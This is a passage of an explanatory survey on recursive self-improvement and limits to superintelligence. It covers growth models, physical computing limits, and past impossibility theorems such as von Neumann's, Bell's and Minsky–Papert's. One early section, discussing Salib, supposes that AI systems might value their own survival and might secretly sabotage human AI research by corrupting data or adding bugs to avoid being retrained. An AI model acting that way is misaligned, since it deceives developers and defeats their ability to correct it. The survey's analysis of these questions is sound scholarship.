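Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for agents that demand proof before they trust a successor. Salib's argument applies to agents that only weigh the risks, but such an agent may decide to take them. Suppose an AI would make 1 million paper clips alone, 100 million with an aligned successor, and none if the successor turned against it. If it cares only about the expected number of clips, it should build the successor whenever the chance of alignment is above 1%. An AI that valued its own survival would be more cautious. But as Salib notes, people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, so refusing to build a successor might not save it.

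### Copies, small changes and competition

An AI could avoid some of the danger by running exact copies of itself. Salib replies that if its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy will want to bend the metal itself. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members intended, as companies and governments do. These difficulties don't arise for every goal or every use of copies. An AI whose goal is for a disease to be cured has no reason to mind which copy finds the cure. It could also limit each copy to one short task.

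Another option is faster hardware, which Salib accepts would be relatively low-risk. But an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. Salib adds that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities. An AI whose developers bought it faster chips would not need to build a factory.

Small changes are easier to check than a wholly new design. An AI could alter one component, test the result, and let a copy of its old version decide whether to adopt the change. Each step would still carry some risk, which would add up over a long series of changes. A cautious AI might therefore stop early, but it could still make some improvements without that risk, such as replacing a slow routine with a faster one that it can prove gives the same answers.

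Competition could push even a reluctant AI to go ahead. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, sets out the choice as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries. Starting recursive self-improvement brings a party a benefit of 1, but causes expected damage r to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each ends up with 1 − 2r. Three outcomes are possible:

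- If r is below 1/2, both gain by starting.
- If r is between 1/2 and 1, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If r is above 1, each does better by not starting.

But the damage might not add up, because the process may be either disastrous or harmless no matter how many parties start it. Then if r is above 1, neither party wants to start alone, but each wants to start if the other does, since any damage will happen anyway. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles, the other gains nothing by not lighting any.

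The same reasoning applies to AI systems deciding whether to build successors. Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. But an agreement would have to include every system able to start the process, and developers would keep making new ones.

The most obvious problem for the refusal argument is that people continue to build more capable AI, even though many of them understand the risk and none has solved alignment. Salib blames this partly on competition, and admits that people might build a superintelligence directly even if every AI refused to help. To prevent that, AI systems might sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. They would have to avoid detection, because developers who caught them could retrain them or use other models.

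Today's AI systems show little reluctance to work on other AI systems. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked one to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It trained a small one without further help and, when asked to improve it, tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, so this doesn't show what an AI would do if its successor could threaten it. But the refusal argument applies only to an AI with its own goals that understands a successor might not share them. Salib explicitly excludes simpler tools that people use to improve AI, and a company could use such tools to build a superintelligence.

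### Rewriting the standard of improvement

An AI that judges each change to itself by its present goals may eventually change the procedure it uses to judge changes. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a revised procedure will select successors, any guarantees for the old procedure need checking again. Perrier goes further and argues that a system able to rewrite its whole standard of comparison may have no lasting identity.

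Perrier represents the state of a system as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each part of the system. Three operators act on it:

- U updates the system.
- D tells the parts apart by multiplying each by a different label.
- R produces the system's description of itself, and is built from D.

All three are linear so, for example, doubling the input doubles the output. The commutator [U, D] = UD − DU is zero when the order of the two operations does not matter. The update then preserves the distinctions that D makes, and otherwise it disturbs them.

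Perrier proves that the disturbance usually spreads to R. If R = D², for instance, then

[U, R] = [U, D]D + D[U, D]

so R is disturbed as well, unless the two terms cancel. They do cancel if there are two parts with the labels 1 and −1, because D² then gives both parts the same label and no longer tells them apart.

To keep a fixed identity in Perrier's sense, a system needs a projector that commutes with U, D and R. A projector is an operator that selects part of the system and discards the rest. In Perrier's "class A" systems, R depends on D, and U disturbs the projector for every part that D distinguishes. Perrier concludes that these systems have no unconditional identity "in general".

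Those last two words matter, because some class A systems do have one. Take a system with four parts, labelled 1 to 4, and let R = D. Let the update swap part 1 with part 2, and part 3 with part 4. It disturbs every part, so the system belongs to class A. Yet the projector that selects parts 1 and 2 commutes with all three operators. Similarly, if the two people in each department exchange jobs, everyone has a new job but each department still has the same people.

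The link to the liar paradox is also looser than it sounds. In Perrier's algebra, the liar sentence produces a contradiction if the act of referring collapses into the thing it refers to and every sentence must be either true or false. For class A systems, Perrier proves only that describing the updated system can give a different result from updating the old description. That mismatch is not a contradiction, and it need not stop a system from working, just as software often runs with out-of-date documentation.

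The algebra also leaves out many real systems. Training a neural network is not in general a linear operation on its state. Perrier excludes systems that store features holistically, with no separate test for each, which may rule out many neural networks. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Promptbreeder, a system that rewrites the prompts it uses to write new prompts, also fall short of class A because part of the standard of comparison stays fixed in both.

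Perrier places superintelligence in class A by assuming that it must be able to modify every part of itself. But a system could greatly exceed human performance without ever changing some part of itself, such as a fixed set of tests. Perrier's result concerns whether a system remains the same system, and doesn't show that it would become less capable. An AI that cared about remaining itself would have a reason to leave part of its standard unchanged, which would keep it out of class A.

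## Physical limits and diminishing returns

An AI that is able and willing to improve itself still has to run on hardware, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter or energy can do. Whether these limits could prevent superintelligence depends on how far they are above what the human brain can do.

### The Landauer limit and the brain

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes to another part of the computer, the computer has only moved it. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At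 room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. With the same power, a computer could erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Estimates of how much computing the brain does are much less certain. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many FLOP/s (basic arithmetic operations per second) would be enough to do everything a brain can do. The main estimate starts from the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons and the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between them. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, signals cross these connections 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per crossing gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

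Other methods give a wider range. Scaling up from models of the retina gives from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and one very detailed model of a neuron could imply about 10²¹ for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Even a correct estimate of this kind would not be a minimum. It would show that this much computation is enough, but a better design might need less, just as a better-designed bridge might need fewer bricks than an old one.

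We can't compare these estimates directly with the Landauer limit, because one arithmetic operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits. Carlsmith calculates that with today's multiplication circuits, the limit would cap a 20-watt computer at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 10,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that is probably enough to match the brain, and 100 times the top of the main range. But if matching the brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s, a computer with these circuits could not do it on 20 watts.

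An AI can, however, use more power than the 20 watts a human brain runs on. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. Landauer's principle also sets a minimum amount of heat only for erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing, so in principle there is no minimum amount of heat per calculation.

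Having enough hardware also doesn't make a machine intelligent. When Carlsmith wrote, the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the main range of his estimates, but nobody had software that could use it to do what a brain does.

### Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits

Other limits apply to how fast matter itself can process information. Bremermann's limit is the energy in a piece of matter, mc², divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics have objected to the derivation, partly because it misinterprets the uncertainty principle. He instead uses a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which says that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to a clearly distinguishable one (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). The system can therefore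 perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram.

No engineer is likely to get near this figure. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would have to turn its matter into something like a thermonuclear explosion to use all its energy for computing. It might also need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, to get rid of its errors. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is still 10²⁵ times the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain.

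These limits do rule out some feats. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. Trying every setting of 400 true-or-false variables would take about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, so even a computer the size of the universe couldn't have finished by now, though people can't solve problems this way either.

### The growth equation

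A ceiling this high would leave plenty of room for improvement, but progress towards it might still be very slow. A common model of self-improvement is

dI/dt = cIᵏ

where I is the system's intelligence, t is time, and c sets the initial speed. The exponent k describes how much each gain helps with the next. If k is 1, a system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If k is 1/2, it improves only 41% faster, and if k is 2, four times as fast.

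Let I start at 1. If k is 1, then I = eᶜᵗ, which is exponential growth. For any other k,

I = (1 + (1 − k)ct)^(1/(1 − k))

If k is below 1, intelligence keeps rising but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. If k is above 1, the expression in brackets reaches zero when t = 1/((k − 1)c), and I becomes infinite at that time. The table shows how long growth takes if intelligence initially rises by 10% a year (c = 0.1).

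| k | Time to double | Time to grow 10-fold | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 90 years | 990 years |
| 1/2 | 8.3 years | 43 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 23 years | 46 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years |

All four systems reach 100 times their original intelligence, which was Chalmers's example of superintelligence. How long they take depends heavily on both the exponent and the starting rate. With k at 1/2, a starting rate ten times as high cuts the time from 180 years to 18.

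No value of k creates a ceiling, because cIᵏ never falls to zero at a finite level of intelligence. Gains that halve with each generation would create a ceiling, but they shrink much faster than gains under this equation. So evidence that research is getting harder doesn't by itself show that progress will stop.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord applies to AI a model from economics that suggests what k might depend on. Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Some of their work overlaps, so research might speed up by only 68%. The remaining ideas are also harder to find. If that alone would slow percentage growth by 29%, growth still gets about 19% faster with each doubling (1.68 × 0.71 ≈ 1.19), and k is 1.25. If it would slow percentage growth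 by half, growth gets 16% slower with each doubling, and k is 0.75.

The result therefore depends on which effect is stronger. Ord points out that this is a model of efficiency and strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. It leaves out any improvement in each AI researcher's intelligence.

### Between exponential and infinite growth

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches infinity by a fixed date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If intelligence A grows at a rate f(A), the time it takes to reach infinity is

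∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, so A never does. The same is true if f(A) = A log A, although A then grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three, and 27 quadrillion after four.

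If growth is continuous, only a narrow range of functions grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time. But developers build AI systems one after another, and when growth happens in steps, this behaviour is normal. Suppose each generation takes a year and adds A² to the previous level, A. Starting from 1, the levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one year, when the stepwise version has reached 2.

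Growth in steps can still reach infinity by a fixed date if each generation takes half as long as the last, as in the calculation that Chalmers quotes. It cannot do so if the generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, because the total time grows without limit. Even then, a million generations would take only about 14 years.

Ord doubts that developers can shorten the generation time indefinitely. Replacing today's method of printing chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can revise the program around a model in seconds, but that loop improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains. Ord thinks a likely course is that growth starts exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off.

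But whether growth could ever reach infinity has little bearing on superintelligence. Ord uses two processes to show how sharp the boundary is, and they also illustrate this point. In one, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2ᴬ. A never becomes infinite, yet if it starts at 1, it has 620 digits after about two years and one month. In the other, the nth generation takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ years and adds 1/n to A. Here A does reach infinity, but only after about 100 years, and it rises by only about 10 in the first 10 years.

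Ord does not think slower growth would be safe either. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI's intelligence will grow fast for long enough to bear out the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he defines this as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human through a sustained period of accelerating growth. In one model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that such strong claims need unusually strong evidence, since rapid growth often levels off. For example, a 1960 model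 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up with Moore's law, a doubling of capacity every two years, by spending far more on research.

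The strongest reply is that AI could supply the extra research effort. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an 18-fold increase in effort is only about 14% more per doubling. If AI did the research, and each doubling of chip capacity doubled the number of AI researchers, effort would grow much faster than the required 14%. By this calculation, the history of chips is compatible with accelerating growth, even though ideas did get harder to find. However, the calculation assumes that AI can do all the work and that nothing else slows the research.

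Thorstad expects bottlenecks to limit growth. An algorithm is only as fast as its slowest parts allow. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Mines, power stations and chip factories all take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Such bottlenecks are a serious objection to the idea that growth will keep accelerating for many orders of magnitude. But a tenfold speed-up is the case Ord warns about, and it would bring superintelligence much closer.

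Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains.

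This evidence depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill at chess and Go, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in odds. We don't know which scale better represents the ability to design AI, so Ord's point does not establish that intelligence grows exponentially. But linear gains in Elo were enough for chess programs to surpass every human player.

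Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It is weak evidence that returns will stay high over many generations of self-improvement. Turing's talent for design may also have been far above average, and many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without sharing that talent.

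*Rebooting the singularity* answers critics of the singularity hypothesis by separating a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. It also defends strong growth, using evidence from machine learning and a new model of when such growth can occur.

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect rapid growth, but explicitly does not claim that it is physically impossible. Even if this argument succeeds, it gives us reason to doubt a runaway pace without ruling one out. It also leaves open a superintelligence that takes decades to arrive.

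### Prediction and the height of the ceiling

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to show that self-improvement will run into a limit. The argument uses Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by recalcitrance, which is how strongly the system resists being made more intelligent. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear.

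To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall examines prediction, which nearly every intelligent activity requires. An ideal predictor uses Bayes' theorem to update its beliefs. It starts with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for different hypotheses, and adjusts them to fit the data. A system could try to improve its predictions in four ways:

| What it improves | Benthall's limit |
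|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | No calculation can be better than perfect |
| Speed | The hardware has a maximum speed |
| Prior | The system cannot improve it without data |
| Data | No known limit, but the system must get data from outside |

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own code. It would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and these might become harder to get as it improved. Like Mahoney's bound on closed programs, this is a limit on what a system can do without outside help.

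A reply to the forum post *Don't Fear the Reaper*, where Benthall presented the paper, identifies the main problem. Benthall shows that improvement must stop somewhere, which hardly anyone disputes, but not whether it stops just above the human level or far beyond it. Another reply adds that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence *in the range of interest*, and that Benthall offers little evidence that it does. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive.

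A simple calculation shows how much the height matters. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and grows by about 10% a year, but slows as it approaches a ceiling K:

dI/dt = 0.1 × I × (1 − I/K)

In a growth model, an AI's capability would reach 100 after 46 years with no ceiling and after 47 years with a ceiling of 1,000, but would never reach it with a ceiling of 1.5. The equation has the same form for both ceilings, so a theorem that proved only that some ceiling exists would not show whether superintelligence is possible.

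Even Benthall's limit on accuracy may leave more room than it seems to. A system that gets 99% of steps right makes a mistake about once in 100 steps. At 99.9%, it makes one about once in 1,000, so it can do much longer tasks even though its accuracy has risen by less than one percentage point. The prior can also change in practice, because a system can learn from one set of problems which kinds of explanation tend to work and start the next set with better expectations. One of the forum replies calls this a critical part of becoming intelligent, and also points out that a system with internet access would have far more data than it could process in any reasonable time.

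Several considerations suggest that the ceiling is well above the human level. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), lists constraints on the brain that computers need not share. Evolution had to use slow, unreliable cells, fit the brain into a small volume, run it on little energy, and encode its design in a limited genome, and it couldn't start again from scratch. Another forum reply observes that, even within these constraints, evolution produced John von Neumann, who was far more capable than most people and whose brain ran on about as much power as a light bulb.

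These are reasons to expect that better hardware and designs are possible, but they don't show how much more intelligence would result. Ord lists several obstacles that might stop progress long before any ultimate limit, including the limits of silicon chips or neural networks and a shortage of data for skills that people rarely put into words. Another kind of chip or algorithm, or new data, might overcome some of these obstacles.

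The ceiling also differs between subjects. In noughts and crosses it is at the human level, because a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. In chess it is far above the world champion. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would lose some unfair games and fail to predict some chaotic systems. Low ceilings in enough subjects would rule out superintelligence by definition. Nobody has shown that medicine, engineering or politics has a ceiling that low.

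## Impossibility theorems in physics and early neural networks

Past impossibility theorems in science have a mixed record. Sadi Carnot's limit on heat engines (1824) and John Bell's theorem about quantum mechanics (1964) have held up well. John von Neumann's proof about quantum mechanics (1932) and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's theorems about early neural networks (1969) led many people to believe that much more was impossible than the proofs had shown. The mathematics is correct in all four, but they differ in what they assume and in how well people understood which systems they covered.

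### Carnot's limit on heat engines

A heat engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work, and releases the rest into something cold. Carnot, a French military engineer, argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one. A reversible engine is an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold side to the hot side. In modern terms, the highest possible efficiency is

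1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures in kelvins. Between 600 and 300 kelvins, the limit is 50%.

Suppose someone invents an engine that reaches 60% efficiency between these temperatures. From every 100 joules of heat, it produces 60 joules of work and releases 40 joules to the cold side. We can use 50 joules of that work to run a reversible engine backwards, which takes 50 joules of heat from the cold side and delivers 100 joules to the hot side. The hot side is back where it started, the cold side has lost 10 joules, and we have 10 joules of work left over. Together, the two engines could drive a ship without fuel by cooling the sea. That would be a perpetual motion machine, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

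Carnot's argument covers every engine that works in cycles between two temperatures, including designs nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on details such as steam or pistons. It does depend on perpetual motion being impossible. A single working perpetual motion machine would refute that, but inventors have tried to build one for centuries without success. His original version also wrongly assumed that heat is a fluid that engines never use up. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument without that assumption, and the limit still held.

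Engineers also know that, despite the limit, they can make the hot side hotter or use a fuel cell, which gets electricity from fuel without being a heat engine.

### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that determine every result in advance. In a 1932 book, von Neumann offered a proof that no such properties exist.

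Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the proof to four assumptions, of which the crucial one is additivity. Take a large collection of particles prepared in the same way, and let Exp(R) be the average result of measuring some quantity R on them. Then

Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

even if nobody can measure R and S on the same particle at the same time. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule. Hidden variables would divide the collection into groups in which every measurement has a certain result, and von Neumann required each group to obey the rule as well.

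Electron spin shows why no group of electrons whose results are all certain can obey the rule that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let R be the spin along a vertical line and S the spin along a horizontal one. In quantum mechanics, R + S is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring it gives about +1.41 or −1.41. If every result in a group is certain, each average is that result, so the rule requires the results for R and S to add up to the result for R + S. But R and S are each +1 or −1, so they can only add up to 2, 0 or −2. From this, von Neumann concluded that there are no hidden variables.

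The mistake is applying the rule to each group. Suppose we prepare electrons so that the vertical result is always +1. Quantum mechanics then predicts that the horizontal result is +1 half the time and the diagonal result is +1 about 85.4% of the time. We can imagine that each electron carries a fixed answer for each of the three measurements, in these proportions. The vertical answers average 1, the horizontal 0, and the diagonal about 0.707. Multiplying the diagonal average by √2 gives 1, which is the sum of the other two averages. The averages therefore add up across the whole collection, although the answers do not add up for any single electron.

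Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, raised this objection in 1935. Additivity is obvious for two quantities that we can measure together. For other quantities, it follows only from quantum mechanics' formula for averages, which might not hold for groups that differ in some property quantum mechanics leaves out. Assuming that the formula holds for such groups means assuming that no such property exists, which is what von Neumann was trying to prove. *Grete Hermann* (2008) reports that scientists almost completely ignored the objection for nearly 30 years. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's reputation.

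In 1952 the physicist David Bohm produced a counterexample, a theory in which particles always have definite positions, a wave guides their motion, and the predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics. According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), Bohm's theory prompted many papers about von Neumann's proof, the most influential by Bell. In 1966 Bell identified the same gap Hermann had found, apparently without knowing of her work. Hidden variables have to reproduce the quantum averages only when all the groups are combined. The Ingenia theorem has a similar gap, because it requires a learning method to work on arbitrary data when the method only has to learn human behaviour.

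No experiment could have tested von Neumann's assumption directly, because physicists can measure only whole collections, and additivity holds for those. But anyone could have looked for a counterexample, and the one with three fixed answers takes only a few lines to write out.

Bell also proved a better version, which assumes additivity only for quantities that we can measure together. It still rules out hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. But he pointed out that this version also makes a questionable assumption, that a measurement's result never depends on what else we measure at the same time.

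### Whether critics misread von Neumann

Some scholars think Hermann and Bell were unfair to von Neumann. Dennis Dieks argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit within the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. Dieks and Jeffrey Bub also read additivity as a definition, which cannot be false. On their reading, if nobody can measure R and S together, R + S means the quantity whose average is the sum of their averages.

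Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann had another way to define R + S, using the mathematical operators that represent R and S in quantum mechanics. This is how R + S came to be √2 times the diagonal spin. Additivity is then a further claim, and it can fail. They also note von Neumann's strong conclusion that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. On either reading, Bohm's theory is possible, so the proof rules out far less than most physicists thought.

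### Bell's theorem

In Bohm's theory, what an experimenter does to one particle can instantly affect another far away. Bell wanted to know whether every hidden-variable theory that makes the right predictions must have this feature, and in 1964 he proved that, under certain assumptions, it must.

A version from 1969 has a short proof. Two particles fly apart to two distant stations. An experimenter at the first station measures either A or A′, and one at the second measures either B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1. Suppose that hidden variables fix all four answers in advance, and that the choice of measurement at one station has no effect on the result at the other. For each pair of particles, we can then write

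AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that for suitable measurements the average reaches 2√2, or about 2.83.

The experimenters can measure only one of the four products on each pair, so they have to estimate each average from a different set of pairs. This requires the further assumption that their choice of measurement is independent of the hidden variables.

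The theorem covers every theory that meets these conditions, whatever its hidden variables, and physicists can test the limit it sets. In 1982 Alain Aspect's group changed the measurement settings while the particles were in flight, too late for a signal at the speed of light to pass between the stations. The results exceeded Bell's limit and agreed with quantum mechanics. Later experiments have also exceeded the limit, including several in 2015 that closed the main loopholes at the same time.

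At least one of the assumptions must therefore be false, but physicists still disagree about which. Bohm's theory gives up the assumption that distant choices have no effect. Superdeterminism holds that the experimenters' choices are linked to the hidden variables. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, so a measurement does not have a single result. The theorem rules out none of these views, because each rejects one of its assumptions.

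### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, is a simple neural network that can classify pictures on a grid of black and white squares. Each of its detectors outputs 1 or 0 depending on the colors of some of the squares. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights, and Rosenblatt's learning rule always finds weights that work if any exist.

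In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) investigated when such weights exist. They had to restrict the detectors, because otherwise a single detector could compute the answer. In their main results, each detector receives input from only a limited number of squares or a limited area.

One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether the number of black squares is odd. Minsky and Papert had already proved in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) that at least one detector must see the whole grid. They first showed that we need to consider only detectors that report 1 when all the squares they look at are black. Parity depends on how many squares are black but not on which ones, so we can average the weights over every rearrangement of the squares. Detectors that see the same number of squares then have the same weight. The total is then a polynomial in n, the number of black squares,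 with degree no higher than the largest number of squares that any detector sees. But the total has to be below the threshold when n is 0, above it when n is 1, below it when n is 2, and so on. On a grid of 100 squares, it must cross the threshold 100 times, so its degree must be at least 100 and some detector must see all 100 squares.

With two squares, this is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one square is black. If each detector sees only one square, the detectors produce a straight line, which cannot rise above the threshold and then fall back below it.

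The proof depends on the restriction on each detector's input. Without that restriction, 20 detectors are enough to compute parity on 20 squares. The first reports whether at least one square is black, the second whether at least two are, and so on. If their weights alternate between +1 and −1, the total is 1 for an odd number of black squares and 0 for an even number. Each detector is a small perceptron, so this is a network with two layers. Minsky and Papert described this construction in the same 1967 paper.

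Their other well-known task was connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end would join them, but changing both ends would leave it in two pieces. If the threshold is 0 and the total for the original figure is −1, changing either end alone must add more than 1. Because no detector covers both ends, changing both adds more than 2, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Minsky and Papert extended this result to detectors that can cover squares anywhere on the grid, as long as each covers a limited number. On a grid of 100 by 100, some detectors would have to cover many hundreds of squares.

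### A verdict on all neural networks

These theorems rule out one approach to machine vision, a single layer of adjustable weights on top of detectors with a limited view, but many people took them as a judgment against neural networks in general. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) calls the work on parity and connectedness one of the main causes of scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) recalled that people had read the book as proof that the approach was dead, although it had "really demonstrated something much less than this". He conceded that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were central to the field.

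The book may not have been the only cause of the slowdown in research. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that Minsky and Papert argued in the book's 1988 edition that research had already slowed for lack of new results. By the mid-1960s, groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute had moved on to other work, partly because they could not find a general way to train more than one layer.

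The book offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers, and encouraged researchers to confirm or reject it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, which traces errors back through the layers and adjusts all the weights. Papert described one such network that learned XOR after 2,232 rounds of training. He doubted that these methods would work on problems of realistic size, but today's language models are many-layered neural networks trained by backpropagation.

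People could have tested the broader verdict against the human brain in 1969. The brain is a network of neurons, and a person can work out whether a figure is connected by tracing it, so no valid theorem could show that every neural network must fail at this task.

The theorems are still true. In a forum comment under his name, Minsky pointed out that backpropagation does not refute them, because they concern whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. Parity can be hard to learn even when suitable weights exist. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) considers rules that depend on whether an unknown selection of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Deep networks cannot learn these rules in polynomial time if their training has too little memory or starts with too much randomness, but they can with a carefully chosen starting point and enough memory and precision.

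The same comment also claims that a multilayer network without loops cannot recognise connectedness unless it has roughly as many layers as the picture has points. Minsky admitted he had no decent proof of this, and it is false. A network can first record which black squares touch, then which are within two steps of each other, then four, then eight. For a grid of 10,000 squares, 14 doublings are enough, and each takes about two layers, so the network needs only about 30 layers instead of 10,000. It would still be very large, because the number of units grows roughly with the cube of the number of squares.

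## What a credible barrier theorem must show

Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but many readers thought they applied to far more machines than they did. Other attempts to prove something impossible, in AI and in physics, have gone wrong in different ways. A theorem that ruled out superintelligence would have to avoid all these mistakes.

### Seven requirements

1. The theorem has to define the quantity it limits. A definition can settle the question by itself, as Ismail's did by counting a machine as superhuman only if no human can beat it at any game.
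2. It has to be clear whether the theorem blocks existence, a route or a pace. Zenil's January result closed off one route, and a blogger presented it as proof that AI cannot improve itself.
3. The theorem has to cover every system that people could build, including teams of agents that use tools, collect data and run experiments. Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka proved that a language model must fail at some tasks that take more steps than the model performs for each token (a word or part of a word). As Web Directions explains, people took this as a limit on AI agents, but an agent can write a program to do the calculation and run it.
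4. It has to hold for typical tasks and for approximate success. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved that every language model "hallucinates", by which they meant that it sometimes fails to reproduce a computable function exactly. By that standard, Web Directions points out, a pocket calculator hallucinates too.
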